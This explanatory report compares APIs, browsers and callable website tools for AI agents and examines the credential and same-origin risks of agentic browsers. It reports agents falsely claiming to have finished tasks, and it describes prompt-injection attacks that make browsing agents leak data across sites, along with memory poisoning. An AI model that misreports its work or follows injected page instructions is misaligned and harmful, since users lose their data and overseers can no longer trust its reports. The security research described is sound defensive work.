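Step 5 matters because a failed attempt can still change data. Bechard and colleagues checked 200 tasks that each asked for one new ServiceNow record, and found that terminal agents created two records instead of one in two of the tasks. One of those runs still counted as a success because the test only checked that a matching record existed. Duplicates were rare here, but a hybrid agent could also create them by repeating a half-finished order in the browser.

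Some developers write the fallback into the agent's plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, in which a model plans both an MCP route and an on-screen route before the agent starts, usually with MCP first. If an MCP call returns an error, the agent follows the planned steps on the screen. If the call succeeds, the agent may still look at the screen to check that the call had the intended effect.

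### What fallback costs

If the agent tries the API first and uses the browser only after a failure, the average cost is:

```
cost = API cost + (share of API attempts that fail × browser cost)
```

With Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, an attempt from the terminal costs $0.78 and fails 26.4% of the time, and a browser attempt costs $4.49:

```
0.78 + 0.264 × 4.49 = 1.97 dollars per task
```

That is less than half the cost of always using the browser, and about a third less than the $3.02 cost of Sonnet's actual hybrid, which completed fewer tasks than this procedure would. If the agent detected every failure and the browser then performed as well as it did in the test, the success rate would reach 89.1%.

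Trying the API first saves money when its cost is lower than its success rate times the cost of the browser. For Sonnet, the API costs $0.78, far below the threshold of $3.30. With Song and colleagues' average costs in 2024, trying the API first and falling back on the browser would have cost about $1.27 per task, compared with $0.10 for browsing alone. Developers need to redo this calculation when they change models.

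The savings also depend on how well the agent recognises failure. If it misses one, it never opens the browser. If it mistakes a success for a failure, it pays for a browser attempt that it didn't need:

| Failures noticed | Successes mistaken for failures | Cost per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | $1.97 | 89.1% |
| All | 10% | $2.30 | 89.1% at best |
| Half | None | $1.37 | 81.4% |
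| None | None | $0.78 | 73.6% |

These figures leave out the cost of the checks. They also assume that the browser costs the same on tasks where the API failed as on the others, although the tasks where the API failed may well be harder. The researchers reset the platform before every attempt, which an agent on a live system can't do.

For Opus 4.6, the formula gives $2.82 per ServiceNow task, slightly more than the hybrid's actual cost of $2.57. A capable hybrid can save money by going straight to the browser for a task like impersonation, where an API attempt is bound to fail.

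### Calls that succeed and change nothing

Impersonation also shows why failures are hard to detect. The terminal agent sent a request to an endpoint that appeared to be the right one. The server returned status code 200, which normally means success, but the agent was still acting as the administrator. A fallback triggered by an error message would not have started.

A call can also do only part of the job. In another ServiceNow task, the agent had to order a laptop with certain software. It followed the official documentation, added the laptop to a cart and checked out. It received a valid request number, but the order didn't include the software options. When working without the documentation, the agent had found a different endpoint that ordered the laptop and its options in one call.

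This was an unlucky case, but documentation didn't help much overall. Across the three platforms, Sonnet's success rate fell from 72.7% without it to 71.8% with it, while Opus's rose from 78.7% to 79.2%. The biggest gain was Sonnet's on ERPNext, the least common of the three platforms.

Reading the record back would have caught the missing laptop options, but this check works only if the agent understands what it reads. In one ERPNext task, the agent had to let a customer receive invoices without a sales order. The relevant field, `so_required`, held the value 0. The agent took this to mean that no sales order was required and left it alone. The field works the other way round, so the agent needed to set it to 1.

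To save money, Fan and colleagues tried leaving out the screenshot after each successful tool call, since the tool's reply was already in the text. They point out that a find-and-replace command, for example, can report success after replacing nothing, and the missing screenshot would then have been the only visible evidence of the failure.

The reasoning version of Qwen also wrongly claimed to have finished 21.7% of all tasks, or about a third of the tasks it failed. The other version did so on 33.0% of all tasks. Larger models may make this mistake less often. But an agent that decides for itself when to fall back on the browser won't switch to it when it wrongly claims to have finished.

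### The order in Anthropic's products

According to Anthropic's help pages, Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, first uses a connector (a ready-made link to a service such as Gmail or Slack) if one is available. Without a connector, it may use a browser, and after that it can operate the screen directly. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) describes this as using the most precise tool first.

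Speed is one reason for the order. Anthropic says, for example, that Claude can send a Slack message through a connector in a few seconds but takes much longer on the screen, according to heise online's *Claude's Computer Use is coming to Cowork and Code*. For developers building their own agents, Anthropic's *Computer use tool* recommends the browser tool over general screen control for tasks that stay inside web pages, because that tool works on the page itself and doesn't need a full desktop.

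Agents don't always follow a stated order of preference. Bechard and colleagues included a similar preference in their hybrid agent's prompt, but Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, still used the browser for most of its actions. Anthropic has more ways to enforce the order in its own product because it controls both the model's training and the software around it.

Permission rules and safety advice can also keep an agent from falling back on the browser or the screen. In Claude Code, the user must approve each application before Claude can control it on the screen, and the approval lasts for one session. For Cowork, Anthropic strongly advises against using the browser to manage financial accounts, medical information or other people's personal data. If a user's bank has no connector, following that advice means doing the banking without Claude.

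## Turning websites into callable tools

When a service has no suitable API, an agent can click through its pages, but it has to work out the steps again on every visit. Researchers and browser makers have looked for ways to turn a site's functions into tools that an agent can call. On a classified ads site, for example, an agent could use a single `search` tool that takes search words such as "blue kayak", a category and a sort order. The agent could build that tool from its own recorded clicks or by copying the request that the page sends to the site's server. A developer could also write it as a wrapper for the page, or the site could provide it.

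### Recording clicks as functions

An agent can practise on a site before any user gives it a task. Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWeaver*, had GPT-4o explore websites this way and save what it learned as Python functions containing Playwright commands. On Drugs.com, for example, it learned to identify a pill:

1. The agent looks at the site and proposes a short, reusable task, in this case finding a pill by its imprint, colour and shape.
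2. It attempts the task in the browser, and a language model judges from the actions and screenshots whether it succeeded.
3. If so, a model rewrites the actions as a function, with arguments in place of the particular imprint, colour and shape.
4. The agent runs the function on test values and repairs it if it fails.

The pill function needed such a repair. An early version couldn't click "Search" because its description of the button matched several elements on the page, so the agent wrote a more exact description.

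After 160 rounds of practice per site, the functions raised GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena from 22.6% to 29.8%. The functions GPT-4o had made also raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 9.2% to 14.1%. On 57 tasks from four live websites, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, or about nine more tasks. On one of the four, a car site, GPT-4o completed one of nine tasks with or without the functions. The functions often took it to the right page, but it failed at the last steps, which required interpreting what was on the screen.

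On live sites, Zheng and colleagues told the exploring agent to avoid actions with side effects, such as creating accounts or contacting people. This restriction is sensible, but it keeps the agent from practising many of the actions people would want tools for, such as placing an order.

*WALT* (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) starts from functions the site already offers, such as searching, sorting and posting. One agent demonstrates a function, and the software records several ways of finding each page element the agent uses. A second agent turns the recording into a script, then tries to shorten it. Many sites put the search terms and sort order in the page's address, so the script can often open the right address directly. On the test site for classified ads, sorting by price requires changing only two values in the address.

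A fresh browsing agent then tests the tool, and the second agent corrects whatever fails. Only tools that pass within a fixed number of attempts go into use. A script can still leave a step, such as uploading a file, to a model, as three of the nine tools for the classifieds site did. If a script fails during a real task, a new agent finishes that part in the browser.

The tools raised GPT-5-mini's success rate on the classifieds site from 57.5% to 61.5% and cut its average number of steps from 8.9 to 6.5. The search tool worked in almost all of its 262 uses, so the agent's remaining failures mostly had other causes. In one task, the agent found the most expensive boat pictured on water but couldn't reliably submit the five-star rating the user had asked for.

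Less detail is available about live sites. A later version of *WALT* (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports 252 tools found on 139 real websites, fewer than two per site, and a 20.5% improvement in success rate over an agent without tools.

A recorded function depends on the page staying much the same. A redesign can move or rename the elements the function needs. Sites also run A/B tests, which show different visitors different versions of a page, so a function may work on one visit and fail on the next. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, can stop the function.

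The agent can also misuse a function that works. On the recipe site Cookpad, GPT-4o picked the right function to search for gluten-free chocolate chip cookies without nuts. But it entered "chocolate chip, -nuts", a query format the site didn't support, and got no results.

### Which models benefit

Zheng and colleagues found that the functions helped the weaker model more, while Prabhu and colleagues found that stronger models gained more. Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, tried to settle the question with a larger test. They ran five models with SkillWeaver's functions, with WALT's tools, and with the human-made APIs from *Beyond Browsing*, each in its own agent software. These are the WebArena success rates without and with tools, leaving out tasks that span several sites:

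| Model | Human-made APIs | WALT | SkillWeaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5% → 49.9% | 52.9% → 50.9% | 39.2% → 37.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3% → 38.9% | 46.2% → 46.0% | 26.0% → 27.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1% → 22.5% | 24.4% → 28.6% | 11.0% → 13.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2% → 42.7% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 32.8% → 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6% → 31.2% | 35.3% → 40.2% | 23.6% → 22.9% |

The second benchmark was VisualWebArena, whose tasks also require the agent to understand images:

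| Model | Human-made APIs | WALT | SkillWeaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.0% → 35.4% | 52.8% → 51.9% | 37.9% → 34.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% → 24.2% | 46.0% → 47.6% | 25.9% → 24.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 8.9% → 14.4% | 23.9% → 31.0% | 11.2% → 13.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 25.5% → 29.5% | 43.9% → 44.7% | 33.2% → 29.6% |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 11.7% → 17.6% | 38.5% → 41.0% | 22.3% → 20.6% |

The human-made APIs helped every model on both benchmarks, but the model-made tools mainly helped models weaker than the one that made them. GPT-5-mini probably made WALT's tools, though Prabhu and colleagues don't name the model and Lou and colleagues inferred it from the software's default setting. The three models that did worse than GPT-5-mini without tools all gained from WALT's tools, while GPT-5 did slightly worse with them. SkillWeaver's functions are based on recordings from GPT-4o. GPT-5-nano, the only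 model clearly weaker than GPT-4o, was also the only one that gained from those functions on both benchmarks.

Many of these changes are only one or two points, which could be chance with fewer than a thousand tasks per benchmark. Lou and colleagues therefore also varied the maker. They had three models build WALT tools for the Reddit clone, then gave each set to three users:

| Maker of the tools | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano |
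|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 47.4% | 38.6% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 37.7% | 31.6% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39.5% | 33.3% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 43.0% | 29.8% |

GPT-4o's tools lowered GPT-5's score by almost ten points but raised GPT-5-nano's by seven. A recorded function repeats the route its maker found through the site. That helps a model that couldn't have found the route itself, but the route may be worse than one a stronger model would have taken. The same test with SkillWeaver on the shop-administration site showed a similar but weaker pattern, and GPT-5-mini improved even with GPT-4o's functions. Each of these tests used a single website.

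For a developer, this suggests having an expensive model explore the site once and a cheap one use the functions it records every day. Recording functions with a weaker model for a strong one to use could easily be a waste of effort.

The gains from human-made APIs are also weaker evidence for them than they appear. On WebArena, the APIs raised GPT-5's score by 13.4 points to 49.9%, which is still below the 52.9% it scored in WALT's software with no tools. The software built for the human-made APIs gives the model long, untidy page text and, by default, no screenshots, so the agent had more to gain from using APIs instead of the page.

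### Too many tools, and tools that do too much

Lou and colleagues sorted the tools by complexity. A simple tool might open the orders page, a medium one might search for a product, and a complex one might do that search and then mark the product as on sale. SkillWeaver had far more complex tools than the other two collections, and agents left a large share of its functions unused across all WebArena tasks. A function that does a whole job is useful only for that job, and it often depends on the page being in a particular state when it starts.

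The researchers recommend that tools handle only fixed, repeatable operations and leave decisions to the agent. An agent can then combine several simple tools for a job that no single tool covers. It did this most often with the human-made APIs:

| Tools | Used none | Used one | Used two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made APIs | 11% of tasks (39.0% successful) | 37% (50.3%) | 52% (41.2%) |
| WALT | 45% (56.3%) | 37% (43.6%) | 18% (32.1%) |
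| SkillWeaver | 21% (42.1%) | 54% (39.2%) | 25% (27.5%) |

Tasks that need two tools are probably harder, so this doesn't show that using a second tool makes an agent fail. The clearer difference is in coverage, as agents used at least one human-made API in 89% of tasks but a WALT tool in only 55%.

Agents generally used more tokens with tools, even where the tools replaced long series of clicks. The increase was largest with the human-made APIs, which average 437 per site, because the agent has to search through them and read their descriptions. SkillWeaver averages 88 functions per site and WALT eight. WALT's tools reduced the number of steps per task, SkillWeaver's made little difference, and the human-made APIs added steps. None of these counts includes the work of making the tools.

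Lou and colleagues also turned SkillWeaver's functions into written instructions, which the agent could read and adapt but not run. GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the functions or with neither. It could skip a step that didn't fit the page, which it couldn't do inside a function. GPT-5-nano did better with the functions, probably because it struggled to decide which instructions to follow.

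In a final test on two sites, the agents did worse without screenshots, whether or not they had tools. But their performance dropped less with tools in five of the six comparisons, because an agent that calls a function depends less on seeing the page.

### Copying the requests behind a page

When a person searches for a kayak, the page often sends a request to the site's server, receives a list of ads as structured data, and displays them. An agent that copies the request can get the list without loading the page. The site built this interface for its own pages, so the interface usually has no public documentation.

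Tham, Garcia and Hahn (2026), in *Internal APIs Are All You Need*, describe Unbrowse, a system that finds such requests and shares them between agents. Tham works for the company that makes it. Unbrowse works in five steps:

1. An agent does a task in a browser while Unbrowse records the network traffic.
2. Unbrowse discards advertising, analytics and images, and keeps requests that look like API calls, such as those that return structured data.
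3. It works out which parts of each request vary, what the reply contains, and what login the request needs.
4. It publishes a description and some client code in a shared index, but keeps the user's credentials encrypted on the user's own machine.
5. Another agent with a similar task finds the description, downloads it, and sends the request with its own user's credentials. If it finds nothing suitable, it opens a browser and the process starts again.

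Once a request was in the agent's local store, Unbrowse returned the answer in 950 milliseconds on average across 94 sites, compared with 3,404 for a browser. The browser ran a fixed script, so the saving should be larger over a browsing agent, which has to wait for a model at every step. But the test also favoured Unbrowse, because the researchers drew the sites from its existing index and excluded tasks for which the browser script couldn't extract the same data. All the tasks involved looking something up, so the results don't show how well the method works for placing an order or changing a setting.

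Finding a request for the first time is slower, averaging 12.4 seconds across 20 new sites. Unbrowse published usable descriptions for 18 of those sites. At the average speeds, an agent has to reuse a request about four times to make up the lost time. This is the main argument for sharing, since a thousand users together will repeat a search that often, even though one user may never do so.

Sharing also makes it possible to charge agents for access. An agent pays $0.001 to $0.005 to search the index and $0.005 to $0.02 to download a description, and most of the download fee goes to the people whose agents found the request. Tham and colleagues estimate that finding that request again in a browser would cost $0.10 to $0.53, mostly for model tokens. The fee is worth paying only while it is below that cost, which will fall as models get cheaper.

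A site can change an undocumented request without notice. Every six hours, Unbrowse rechecks requests that only read data, looking for missing fields and changed formats. It can't safely recheck a request that buys something.

The index is also open to abuse. Before publishing a description, Unbrowse checks that it is complete and well formed, but not that the request it describes works. An attacker could publish a description that sends a user's search terms or login details to the attacker's own server. Tham and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also pass the first check and redirect the request later. They describe using the indexed requests without a site's consent as a legal grey area.

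Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, object to relying on a site's web API, including the internal one behind its pages. They argue that it offers far fewer actions than the pages do. For example, sorting a list of products may happen entirely inside the page. They also consider internal interfaces unsafe for agents, because the site assumed a browser would send the requests. An agent with a powerful API key might bypass a password prompt or a two-factor check, and unrestricted use could run up large costs for the site.

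The first objection applies more to official APIs than to copied requests. A page must request anything it needs from the server, so a site's internal interface often covers more than its official API. An agent can also sort a list itself once it has the data. The more serious limit for Unbrowse is that its index contains only requests that some agent has already triggered.

The safety objection is stronger, even though Unbrowse uses the user's own login rather than a more powerful key. A page might show a "Delete this account?" prompt before sending the request that deletes it, and an agent that sends the request directly skips that prompt. A carefully built site would also enforce such checks on its server, but an agent can't easily tell which sites do.

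### Typed actions

Jiang and colleagues argue that agents should use "web verbs", functions that each do one recognisable thing on a website. A verb specifies the type of each input and returns structured data. Its code may call an official API or operate the page, but the agent uses it the same way in either case. Unlike SkillWeaver, the proposal relies mainly on developers to write and maintain the functions, though a model could help.

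Their example for Google Maps is `get_direction`, which takes a starting point and a destination. It works as follows:

1. It opens the directions page and types both places into the search boxes.
2. It clicks the button for driving and waits for the route to load.
3. It reads the travel time, distance and route from the page and returns them as three labelled values.

The agent can use these values in its own program. In one test, a user planned to visit two museums a day for three days in Anchorage and wanted hotels ranked by their total distance to all the museums. The agent wrote a short loop that called `get_direction` for every pair of hotel and museum and added up the distances for each hotel. A browsing agent instead entered the museums as stops on one long route and used its length, so its answer looked reasonable but wasn't based on the total the user had asked for.

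In another test, the agent had to choose seven pieces of furniture with the highest total rating for under $1,000. With three candidates for each piece, a program can check all 2,187 combinations. The browsing agent picked items one at a time until it exceeded the budget, then stopped with some pieces missing.

Jiang and colleagues wrote verbs for more than ten websites and used them to complete over 100 tasks. They chose the tasks themselves and describe a comparison with a browsing agent for only these two. Part of the advantage also comes from letting the agent write a program. A browsing agent that could save distances and add them up in code might also have ranked the hotels correctly.

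A verb that operates a page can break in the same way as a recorded function. The published code for `get_direction` finds the travel time by the label `.Fk3sm`, which Google could change in any redesign. If the whole route panel is missing, the function returns "N/A" instead of an error, and the agent has to notice the failure. But one developer can repair the verb for everyone who uses it, which is an advantage over a browsing agent. Jiang and colleagues also propose that sites label important elements and promise not to change the labels.

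They consider the objection that better models will make ordinary browsing good enough, and reply that a long series of clicks still gives an agent more chances to lose track of the task. In Bechard and colleagues' tests, browsing often matched the terminal but cost more, which gives some support to both sides. The case for typed actions may therefore rest more on lower cost and a record people can check than on higher success rates.

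Another objection is that developers could never write verbs for everything people do on the web. Jiang and colleagues accept this, and would start with common operations, such as search and checkout, and let agents click through the rest. Developers would also have to choose how much each verb does. If one verb handled a whole purchase, the agent couldn't compare products, but if every click had its own verb, the agent would be back to working one click at a time.

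### Tools that a site declares to the browser

WebMCP is a proposed web standard that lets a page offer its own tools to an agent in the browser. As in MCP, each tool comes with a description, but the tools run inside the open page, so the agent doesn't need a separate MCP server or a copied request.

According to Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation site, a web developer can create a tool in two ways. One is to write a JavaScript function and register it with the browser. The other is to add annotations to an ordinary HTML form, which the browser then presents as a tool. For the classifieds site, the description of a tool could look like this:

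```
{
  "name": "search_ads",
  "description": "Search current advertisements",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query":    {"type": "string"},
      "category": {"type": "string"},
      "sort_by":  {"type": "string", "enum": ["price", "date"]}
    },
    "required": ["query"]
  }
}
```

The agent opens the site, and the browser gives it the list of tools on the page. The agent then calls `search_ads` with "blue kayak" and "price". The page's own code runs the search and shows the results on the screen, where the user can follow along. For a purchase, the tool can ask the user to confirm first.

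Because the tool runs in the open page, it can act on things that exist only there, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The site's developers can also update the tool when they redesign the page, but they don't have to. The browser guarantees only that the agent can call the tool. The site determines whether the tool works as described, and a malicious description can contain a prompt injection.

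WebMCP also has practical limits. An agent can't find out whether a site has tools without opening it, and Google designed the system mainly for a visible browser with a person present. A frame from another company, such as a booking form on a restaurant's page, can't offer tools unless the page allows it. A complicated site may need substantial new code. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026), the notice announcing Chrome's trial, mentions the risk that developers will have to duplicate functions already written for the visual interface. Annotating existing forms avoids most of that work.

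WebMCP is still experimental. Chrome is running an origin trial, which lets registered sites use an unfinished feature with their visitors. In a May notice, Chromium planned the trial for versions 149 to 156 and estimated a general release in version 157. Google's documentation still described WebMCP as a trial in October. Microsoft's *WebMCP* page lists a similar trial in Edge that expires on 17 November 2026. As of May, the developers of the engines behind Firefox and Safari had not said whether they would support WebMCP. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, described the specification as a draft with several open issues from a community group of the web standards body W3C.

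No one appears to have published a count of sites that use WebMCP. In May, Chrome for Developers' *15 updates from Google I/O 2026* (2026) mentioned global consumer brands that were experimenting with it and said Gemini in Chrome would "soon" support it. Chromium planned to measure tool use and speed during the trial. Its notice cites interest from the developers of web frameworks and about nine well-rated browser extensions with WebMCP in their names. This shows that developers are curious about WebMCP, but not that people's agents often find a tool on the sites they visit.

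### Who would build for agents

Lù and colleagues want websites to have a third interface, alongside the pages for people and the APIs for developers. Their Agentic Web Interface would give agents a compact view of the site and a set of standard actions. For example, an agent shopping for shoes could request all those in the right size, then have the site sort that list by price. With MCP, they argue, the agent would have to request the whole list again in the new order.

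The interface would also limit what agents can do. A site could hide the user's card details from the agent and require confirmation before it deletes an account. If too many agents arrived at once, some would wait in a queue so that the site stayed fast for people. The interface would send smaller images unless the agent requested more detail.

Lù and colleagues deliberately offer principles rather than a design, so they have no test results. WebMCP provides part of what they ask for, since its tools can act on the list the agent is already viewing. But each site defines its own tool names and arguments, so an agent has to learn a new set on every site. Lù and colleagues want the same action to work the same way everywhere, which would require competing shops to agree on what a search or a checkout involves.

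The benefit to agents is fairly clear. Lù and colleagues calculate that a 20-step task could cost about $40 if the model had to read an extremely large page (a million tokens) at each step. But sites would have to do most of the work, and some would gain more than others.

A hotel or airline that earns money from bookings has reason to help an agent finish one. Chrome for Developers lists travel booking and customer support as uses for WebMCP and notes that the site keeps its own design and branding on screen. Lù and colleagues add that a site would spend less on serving agents if the agents no longer loaded full pages. This saving is a reason to offer tools only for sites that want agents to visit, since a site can also save money by blocking them.

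A site that depends on advertising has less to gain from offering callable tools. Jiang and colleagues suggest verbs that prepare each step and let the user confirm it, so that people still see the pages. Tham and colleagues propose letting sites charge agents $0.001 to $0.01 per call. Whether these fees would replace the lost advertising revenue depends on the site, and they offer no evidence that sites have accepted such an arrangement.

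Browser makers have their own reasons to want sites to declare tools. Google, for example, makes both Chrome and Gemini, and Gemini would work more reliably in Chrome if more sites did. But sites have little reason to add tools before agents use them, and agent developers gain little from supporting tools that few sites have.

Jiang and colleagues think outsiders could break this deadlock by writing verbs for popular sites, as they already write browser extensions. If many people used a verb, the site might replace it with an official version. Until then, its developers would have to repair it after every redesign. The permanent labels that Jiang and colleagues propose would make repairs much easier, but only the site can add them, and a site that doesn't want outside tools has no reason to.

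## What a logged-in browser permits, compared with an API credential

A callable tool doesn't always limit what an agent can do, because the agent's access depends on the credential behind its requests. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that the tools a website offers to ChatGPT use the open page and the user's signed-in session. If a shop offered a `search_orders` tool, the agent calling it would still be in a browser with the user's full rights at that shop.

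### From grant to revocation

Suppose a user connects a scheduling agent to Google Calendar. Most large services handle this with OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access without giving it a password:

1. The agent's developer registers the application with Google and receives an identifier for it.
2. The application sends the user to a Google page that lists the scopes it wants. The user logs in there and accepts or refuses.
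3. Google issues an access token, a string that the application attaches to each request. It typically expires after about an hour.
4. The application usually also gets a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again.
5. Google's server checks the scopes on every request and refuses anything outside them.
6. The user can remove the application in their Google account settings. Google then stops accepting its refresh token, and the user stays logged in everywhere else.

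An access token expires quickly, which limits the damage if someone copies it. But the refresh token can keep access open for months, so a user who tried an agent and forgot about it may still be sharing a calendar with it.

A browser session starts when the user logs in with a password and perhaps a code from a phone. The browser then sends the site's cookie with each request, whether the user or an agent caused it. The cookie contains no list of permitted operations, but some sites add checks, such as asking for the password again before they let the user change an e-mail address.

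| | OAuth token for a calendar | Browser session |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Operations within the scopes, on one service | Nearly everything the user can do on the site |
| Duration | About an hour, renewable until someone revokes it | Minutes at many banks, weeks or longer at many mail services |
| What the service can log | The application and the operation | The user's account, browser and network address |
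| Telling agent from user | Easy, if the agent has its own registered application | Hard, if the agent works in the user's own browser |
| Cutting off only the agent | Revoke the application at the service | Remove the extension or change its settings |

The log matters most after something has gone wrong. If a calendar event disappears, Google can in principle trace the deletion to a particular application. Tracing is harder when the agent uses a key that the user created for their own scripts, because the service may record only the user's name.

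When an agent works in the user's own Chrome, its clicks come from the same computer and with the same cookie as the user's, so the website's records may not distinguish the two. The agent's vendor may not have a full record either. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can work in the user's browser through an extension. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the company keeps no separate complete record of the agent's actions there, only what became part of the conversation, such as screenshots and tool calls. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* makes the user responsible for everything Claude does in the browser, including purchases and messages.

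### Moving one event

Suppose the user asks an agent to move a project review from Tuesday to Thursday. With a calendar-only token, the agent finds the event and sends one request to change its times. In a browser that is also logged in to the user's mail, a shop and a bank, the agent opens the calendar and edits the event there. If all goes well, the result is the same.

| What could go wrong | Calendar-only token | Browser logged in to mail, shop and bank |
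|---|---|---|
| Moving or deleting the wrong event | Possible | Possible |
| Telling all the guests the wrong time | Possible | Possible |
| Sending details of private events to a stranger | Possible, through an invitation | Possible, through an invitation, an e-mail or a web form |
| Reading, sending or deleting mail | No | Possible |
| Ordering goods with a saved card | No | Possible |
| Reading bank statements | No | Possible while the session lasts |
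| Making a payment | No | Possible, unless the bank asks for a further code |
| Taking over other accounts | No | Possible where a site resets passwords by e-mail alone |

A mistaken agent usually does damage close to its task. It might move the wrong review, or reply to an e-mail about the review when the user only wanted the calendar changed. An agent that follows a stranger's injected instruction will go wherever the stranger sends it, so the lower rows of the table matter more. Mail is probably the worst login to expose. Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity-security company Descope, says in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access* that it is particularly dangerous because of password resets.

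An API token can also permit more than a task requires. Google Calendar has no scope that lets an agent move events without also letting it delete them. An event can also have guests and a description, and Google will email an invitation to any address the caller adds. A hijacked agent with no access to mail could therefore copy private notes into a new event and invite the attacker.

A developer can narrow the agent's access further by giving the model only a `move_event` tool, which accepts an event and a new time. The program holds the token and makes the request, so the model cannot use the tool to add a guest. This protection fails if the agent also has a terminal and can find the token on disk.

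### The rule that keeps websites apart

People often have their bank's website and an unfamiliar website open at the same time. Both contain scripts, which are small programs that run in the browser. Without a rule against it, the unfamiliar site's script could request the user's bank statement, the browser would attach the bank's cookie to the request, and the script could read the reply.

The same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, prevents this. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (such as `http` or `https`), host name and port number (which identifies a particular service on that host). A script from one origin can't read a page from another unless the other site allows it. Two pages share an origin only if all three parts match exactly. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives `http://www.example.com` and `http://example.com` as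 different origins, and the `https` version of a page also has a different origin from the `http` one.

The same-origin policy restricts scripts, not users, so a user can read an account number on their bank's page and type it into any other page. A browsing agent can do the same on the user's behalf. The text it reads on the bank's page stays in its context, and it can later type that text into a form on another site. The policy doesn't apply because the browser handles this as ordinary reading and typing.

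An agent can leak private data from one site to another even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues built pages with a frame that displayed private details from another site, such as an insurance account. The user asked BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box on it. In every run, the agent copied the private details into the text box, where the site hosting the page could read them.

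The request made that result likely, because the user asked for the whole page. The researchers saw no such leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other, with no frame and no attack. They also tested five agentic browsers with malicious instructions on the second site, and all five leaked data from the first.

### The Washington study of seven browsers

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington examined how seven products treat this boundary. They ran the tests by hand in late January and early February 2026.

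On one test page, the researchers wrote that a fictional Alice liked cats, and a frame inside it from another site said that she liked horses. They then asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the other site's frame. Other pages tested other tabs, hidden text, password fields and whether the agent would type. If an agent didn't do what they asked, the researchers tried at least three more times in new chats, and they counted one success as enough.

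| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Reads another site's tab | Types into a page when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
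| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Four of the seven could both read another site's frame and act on a page, the two abilities an attacker needs. The researchers completed the attack on only one, Atlas in Agent Mode. Their page told Atlas to include the frame's contents in its summary and type the summary into a form that submitted itself, and Atlas did so. The attack also worked in the other direction, where an attacker used the frame to steal data from the page around it.

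Gemini, Claude and Comet refused to follow the instructions on the page. The researchers used simple instructions and didn't try to find ones that worked, so these refusals are only weak evidence of safety. The University of Washington's press release says that four browsers "create ways" around the policy. That is fair if readers don't take it to mean that four attacks succeeded.

Claude for Chrome (now called Claude in Chrome) stood out because it could run its own JavaScript in a page, even inside another site's frame. It and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read passwords displayed only as dots. Firefox was the most restricted. When the user clicked "Summarize page", it sent the agent the text of the outer page and nothing about any frame.

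Data could also cross between sites through an agent's memory. Near the end of the tests, Comet could list animals from many of the pages it had visited. The researchers point out that a fake bank page could leave a false phone number in an agent's memory, and the agent might later give it to the user as the bank's real number.

These tests show what the agents could do but don't measure how often an attack would succeed. The researchers also chose permissive settings, letting Claude act without asking and letting Atlas use the logged-in state. Many sensitive sites block other sites from displaying them in a frame, or don't receive the user's login cookie when framed. An attack through a malicious advertisement in a webmail page is therefore more plausible than one through a malicious page that embeds a bank's site.

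The researchers reported their findings to all the vendors more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the paper calls thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox's developers hadn't replied when the paper was published, though the university's release says Perplexity declined the report. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now, while the FAQ that Roesner and Kohlbrenner published with it says only to "proceed with caution".

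OpenAI shut down Atlas on 9 August 2026 and has since given ChatGPT's Chrome extension many of the same abilities, including reading open tabs and acting on sites where the user is signed in, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. The table describes the products as they were in early 2026, and the others have changed since then too.

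The problem extends beyond these test pages. The security company Trail of Bits reported working exploits against agentic browsers, which it left unnamed because the vendors had declined coordinated disclosure. Its main recommendation to developers, in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), is to extend the same-origin policy to agents.

### Keeping logins away from the agent

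The surest way to protect a bank account from a browsing agent is to run the agent in a browser that isn't logged in to the bank. Each browser profile has its own cookies and saved passwords, so if the agent uses a profile logged in only to a calendar, the bank's server will refuse it just as it would refuse an API token for the calendar. Anthropic recommends using a separate profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts.

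A browser on another computer has the same effect. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that its remote browser doesn't use the cookies, saved passwords or open tabs on the user's own device. Notebookcheck reported that the cloud browser has been able to log in to sites since 25 August. The session persists for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, so a user who delegates many different jobs could still end up with a cloud browser that is logged in to their mail, shop and bank.

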